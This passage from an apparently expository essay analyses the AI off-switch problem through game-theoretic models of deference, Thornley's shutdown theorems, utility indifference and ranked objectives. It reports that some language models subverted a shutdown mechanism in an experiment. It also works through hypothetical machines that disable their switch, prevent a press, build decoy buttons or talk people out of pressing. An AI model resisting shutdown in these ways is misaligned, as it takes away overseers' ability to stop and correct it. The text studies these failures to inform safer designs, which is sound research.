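The third incentive requires no private information on either side. Suppose a noisily rational human chooses between two options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The machine can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which identifies only the better option. With the summary, she values the better option at 4.

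With β = 1, she picks the better option 98.2 per cent of the time after reading the summary, for an average of 3.93. After reading the manual, she almost never errs when 7 is at stake, but she errs 27 per cent of the time when only 1 is at stake. Her average is then 3.86, so the machine should show her the summary.

The result depends on how she errs. With β = 0.1, she earns 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because knowing when the stakes are high prevents more serious mistakes. The paper proves that for every positive β there is some game in which the machine should interfere. This is much weaker than claiming that the machine should generally simplify what people see.

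A simulation shows the tradeoff between these incentives. A human chose among five products, each with one attribute that she could see and another that only the machine might know. The machine could hide products from her. When it had no private information, hiding products always lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more products it was best to hide. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, which in effect made the choice for her. When she was more rational, hiding too many products made too little use of what she knew.

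### Checking a particular design

An analyst should first list what each side observes, including what each knows about the other's observations, and then solve the game without a channel and again with each channel the design could realistically include. An analyst can solve a small off-switch game by hand. A machine with *n* possible observations has 3ⁿ policies, and the analyst can work out the human's best response to each policy one observation at a time. Larger games are harder. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, though the same question is harder still for Dec-POMDPs in general.

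The payoff and the frequency of deference should be reported separately, because neither predicts the other. Garber and colleagues give a further reason to look at both: the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, and a machine that avoids being stopped in order to maximise it may then do something she would have objected to. For the original file-deletion game, the report would look like this:

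| Channel | Optimal payoff | How often an optimal machine asks | Best payoff if it must always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 50% | 1 |
| Machine reports the code type | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Human reports her version | 2 | 0 to 50% | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 to 100% | 2 |

The ranges arise because several pairs are optimal, and a solver that returns only one of them could misrepresent how much the machine defers. The last column shows how much the payoff falls if the designer requires the machine to ask every time. The loss is 0.75 without a channel, zero if the machine can report the code type, and 1 if the channel carries only the human's version.

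## Whether uncertainty about the goal is enough to make a machine defer

The rule that an uncertain machine should defer has exceptions when the human knows less than the machine, and others even when she knows exactly what the action is worth to her. The theorem for the off-switch game assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that the human has a preference and that her choice reveals her actual preference. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine may not value learning, and that even one that does may not be certain to learn what she actually prefers.

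### A machine that would rather not ask

Good's theorem applies only to agents that maximise expected utility. Many people give extra weight to the worst that could happen, and designers may want machines to do the same. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such a rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability.

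Suppose the fridge robot thinks that clearing out the food is equally likely to be worth 10 or −40, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. If the robot asks, it has a 5 per cent chance of −40, a 50 per cent chance of 0 and a 45 per cent chance of 10. The ordinary average is 2.5, which is better than the 0 it gets by switching itself off. The risk-weighted value is

−40 + 0.95² × 40 + 0.45² × 10 = −1.9,

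so the cautious robot switches itself off without asking. Yet it would act on her permission if it heard it. Her permission would lower the probability of party food to 10 per cent, and acting would then be worth −40 + 0.9² × 50 = 0.5. Before it asks, the robot gives so much weight to a mistaken "yes" that it prefers not to hear the answer.

This robot errs on the safe side, but the same attitude can make a machine carry on without asking. Suppose a robot is heating a house. Leaving the heating on is worth 0, and turning it off is worth 10 if nobody is coming and −40 if the owner expects guests. These are the same figures as before, so the robot leaves the heating on without giving the owner a chance to stop it.

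Both cases depend on the human making errors. If she never erred, asking would turn out at least as well as not asking, whatever the facts were, so the cautious robot would ask too. Risk weighting alone therefore doesn't overturn the theorem.

Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that exact updating is NP-hard, and that a sophisticated machine would know that its updating could fail. If the robot in the original fridge example draws the opposite conclusion from her answer, the effect is the same as if she had made the mistake. The robot should therefore again act without asking if the probability of misreading her is above 31 per cent. A switch that directly cuts the power avoids this problem, because the robot doesn't have to interpret anything.

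### Answers that mislead

Neth's other argument uses an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, a software assistant, considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

Now suppose her answer misleads Rob with probability ε. She may misspeak, deceive herself or have a reason to lie, or Rob may mishear her. Asking is then worth

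0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. This agrees with the earlier formula for a human who errs equally often about good and bad actions.

Good's theorem still holds, but it supports listening to her answer rather than obeying it. If ε is 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.7, while hearing her answer and then deciding for himself is worth 40. Even after a "no", booking is worth 2.8 on average, so Rob would book anyway.

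A defender of the uncertainty approach can reply that Rob is right to book if his beliefs are right. Neth accepts this, but argues that designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior may be just as hard. In his more serious example, a machine is too confident to ask before it stops climate change in a way that permanently turns the sky orange.

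A machine that allows for severe harm has a strong reason to ask. If Rob also allowed a 1 per cent chance that the booking was worth −1,000, he should ask unless more than about a fifth of her answers were misleading. A machine may fail to ask when it should if its prior leaves out severe harms or makes them far too unlikely.

### How likely these departures are

Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture, the basis of current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The theorem describes a machine that someone would have to build deliberately, so it doesn't predict what language models will do. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models learned that they would be shut down before finishing a series of tasks. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown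 mechanism to continue. The models weren't solving an assistance game, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem, but it shows that deference isn't automatic.

Misleading answers are common enough that their rate could plausibly exceed Rob's limit of 1.2 per cent. The rate is much less likely to exceed the fridge robot's limit of 31 per cent when the question is a simple yes or no. Misleading answers are therefore most likely to prevent deference when the machine is nearly sure. Designers can remove some sources of error. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests, lets the agent verify the signature on a shutdown request. Without this check, the agent might refuse only because it doubts who sent the request.

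Any realistic system will have to approximate Bayes' rule, but the choice of approximation may not matter much if it keeps track of the system's uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, ran 1,000 simulations in which a human stated 30 noisy preferences and a robot decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. Three approximate methods that kept track of the robot's uncertainty led to similar decisions. A fourth kept only the most probable utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred.

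### How her choices become evidence

In a *signalling game*, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other interprets it and acts. Benavoli and colleagues treat the human's earlier choices as the message. In their example, the human wants a good risotto and the robot doesn't know how much butter she likes.

1. She compares pairs of recipes. She might prefer 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, and 7 to 5.
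2. The robot uses these choices to estimate her whole utility function. Its model, a *Gaussian process*, gives a normal distribution for the utility of every amount of butter, including amounts she hasn't compared.
3. The robot considers a new recipe. It can use that recipe, keep her usual one or let her decide.

She compares recipes with some noise. If *ν* is her utility function, she chooses a new recipe *x* over her usual recipe *o* with probability

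Φ((ν(x) − ν(o)) / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier and σ measures the noise in her judgement.

To see why the robot's uncertainty matters, suppose that it expects the new recipe to be better by 1 and that σ = 1. Let *s* be the standard deviation of its belief about the difference. With the usual recipe worth 0, the formula in the paper, with the √2 above included, gives these values:

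| Robot's uncertainty *s* | Value of deferring | Value of using the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1 |

As in the original game, a robot that is certain of the goal can only lose by asking someone who errs, and here she would reject the better recipe 24 per cent of the time. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference when she is noisily rational, but it isn't sufficient, because the robot should still act without asking at *s* = 1. In this example, it should defer only if *s* is above about 1.3.

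The original theorem extends to a robot that learns the human's utility from data. A robot that relies on a single best estimate behaves as if it were certain, even when that estimate is poor. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't estimate her utility with a model that gives no measure of uncertainty.

Benavoli and colleagues also show that, because the robot aims only to maximise the human's utility, she does best to report her preferences honestly, except in some cases where she can foresee her own mistakes. To mislead the robot for strategic reasons, as Neth suggests people might, she would need some interest that the model leaves out. The model also assumes that both players know the robot's prior. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice and leave open how their results depend on the prior.

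### Options she cannot compare

The human may be unable to rank two options because she cares about more than one thing. Suppose one risotto is better than another by 3 for taste and worse by 2 for health. She has no fixed rate at which she trades one for the other. If someone forces her to choose, she gives taste a weight *w* that varies from one occasion to the next, and picks the tastier dish if

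3w − 2(1 − w) > 0,

which means that *w* is above 0.4. If *w* averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the tastier dish about 84 per cent of the time and the healthier one otherwise.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person who chooses this way will look noisily rational to a robot that assumes she has a single utility function. The robot in this example concludes that the tastier dish is better by 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 and that she chooses wrongly 16 per cent of the time. If it is certain of that estimate, it calculates that deferring is worth 0.42 and serving the tastier dish is worth 0.5, so it overrides her to avoid errors that she never made. Benavoli and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual way of training language models, which forces people to pick the better of two answers even when they can't compare them.

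They address this by letting her say that she can't choose. The robot then estimates separate utilities for taste and health, and treats one move as better than another only if it scores higher on both. They prove that if she is rational, no other move is better than deferring in this sense.

This guarantee depends on an added rule that protects her choice. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot takes no action when it is undecided. Suppose she keeps her usual dish whenever the new one isn't better on both counts. Deferring then gives (0, 0) here, while serving the tastier dish gives (3, −2). Neither is better on both counts, so without the added rule the robot has no reason to prefer deferring.

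### What Thornley's theorems show

Other researchers have looked for designs in which deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about the goal. Soares and colleagues set out the requirements in 2015. The machine should shut down when asked, neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about why this is difficult. The first concerns a machine that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where these options differ only in how likely they make a press. Under some modest conditions, such as preferring better chances of better outcomes, a machine that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that many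 machines plausibly expect to do more good while running.

The second theorem suggests that useful machines will often have preferences about when they shut down. Suppose a machine discovers from 0 to 5 facts in a run, which can be short or long. Between two runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the machine can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

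The third theorem shows that patience makes the problem worse. Suppose the machine would rather find 101 facts on the second step than 50 on the first, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down immediately or after an idle step. It will then give up 50 facts on the first step if doing so prevents a shutdown on the second and lets it find 101 then.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach have a good reply to the first theorem. In the fridge example with a rational human, the robot values clearing out old food at 10 and being switched off at 0, yet it leaves the switch alone. The theorem doesn't apply because whether the human presses the switch depends on what is in the fridge. If the robot leaves the switch alone and she doesn't press it, the food is certainly old, but if the robot disables the switch, the food could still be for the party. Disabling the switch therefore changes more than the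 probability of a press. This reply no longer works once the robot already knows everything it could learn from whether she presses the switch.

### Indifference to shutdown

A designer can add a correction to the machine's utility so that the machine expects the same total whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. If it expects 10 from staying on and 0 from shutting down, the correction adds 10 to the value of shutting down. The machine then has nothing to gain by preventing or causing a press. Thornley credits the proposal to Stuart Armstrong and considers it promising, though Soares and colleagues found several ways it falls short.

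An indifferent machine also has no reason to keep the button working, and wouldn't give up even 0.01 to repair a broken one. In one of Carey's designs described earlier, the faulty machine expected the same reward from shutting down as from continuing, and a small gain was enough for it to avoid the shutdown order. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adds that indifference doesn't make a machine honest or ensure that its successors can be shut down.

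*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a later design that provably meets all five requirements, but it also describes a case where the machine still accepts correction less readily than its designer would like.

A defender of the uncertainty approach would say that a machine should value the switch because it can learn something when a human presses it. The fridge robot gains 4 from a rational human's decision, so it would give up as much as 4 to repair the switch. But if the human were so unreliable that deferring lowered the expected reward, the same reasoning would lead the robot to disable the switch. An indifferent machine would not have this reason to disable it.

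### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's second and third theorems assume that the machine can rank every pair of outcomes. This suggests another remedy, in which a designer gives the machine preferences only between runs of the same length. The machine's preferences would then be incomplete, whereas in the risotto example the human's were.

Suppose that leaving the button alone gives 4 facts if someone presses it early and 8 if nobody does, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. Preventing the press takes effort, so it gives 7 facts for certain. An ordinary fact-finding machine prevents the press, because 7 is more than the average of 6. A machine without preferences between short and long runs compares only the long ones, so it leaves the button alone, because 8 is more than 7.

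This works only if the machine compares its moves one length at a time. A machine that merely lacks a preference between two moves might still choose to prevent the press. The rule also stops the machine from making any effort to prevent an accidental press, even when the human would want it to. Thornley's 2024 paper describes incomplete preferences as work in progress and doesn't prove that they solve the problem.

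A defender of the uncertainty approach would object that this machine ignores what pressing the button reveals about the human's goal. Thornley criticizes a simpler remedy, training a machine to dislike interfering with its button, because the machine may learn to avoid only the methods it was trained against. It could still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Training a machine to have the right gaps in its preferences could fail in the same way.

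### Ranked objectives

Nayebi gives the machine five objectives in order of importance: defer to the human, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid actions that remove future options, and do the task. Each has a large enough weight that the less important ones cannot outweigh it.

Suppose that task payoffs lie between −40 and 40, and that an irreversible action gets the full penalty of 1 on the fourth objective. The weights 163, 100, 82, 81 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for the human scores 1 on the first objective and acting without her scores −1, so the weighted difference is 326. Truthfulness can change the total by at most 164, irreversibility by 81 and the task by 80, or 325 in all, which is too little to offset that difference. Waiting also leaves the switch usable, so the machine always waits.

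This design makes the machine defer however unreliable the human is, so in the self-driving car discussed earlier, it would let the toddler decide. Nayebi proves that a machine can meet the requirements for a single decision and still do harm on average. The design guarantees a benefit only if the human stops every action that, given what she knows, looks worse than shutting down, and if shutting down isn't itself harmful on average.

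Always deferring can also waste what the machine knows, as it did in the file-deletion game. But Nayebi's machine can send messages, so it could avoid that loss by truthfully reporting which type of code it has.

The weights need a safety margin if the machine has to learn its objectives. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in its estimate of the total score would raise Nayebi's upper limit on the chance of a violation to about 9 per cent. Fixed weights can also fail as tasks accumulate. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 100 and each task is worth 30, a machine with four tasks left has a reason to disobey. Benavoli and colleagues therefore prefer strict priority, where the machine considers its tasks only when its options follow the shutdown instruction equally well.

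Ranking the objectives makes the machine's commitment to defer strong enough, but it doesn't ensure that the machine has learned what counts as interfering with the switch. Nayebi accepts that learning each objective accurately remains a challenge.

A defender of the uncertainty approach could also point out that, even with the ranking, the machine still has to learn what the human wants from the task. Benavoli and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their design, the shutdown instruction takes priority, and the machine uses its uncertainty about her goal to decide when to defer on everything else. They assume that she is never mistaken about whether she wants the machine to shut down, even if she makes mistakes about the task.
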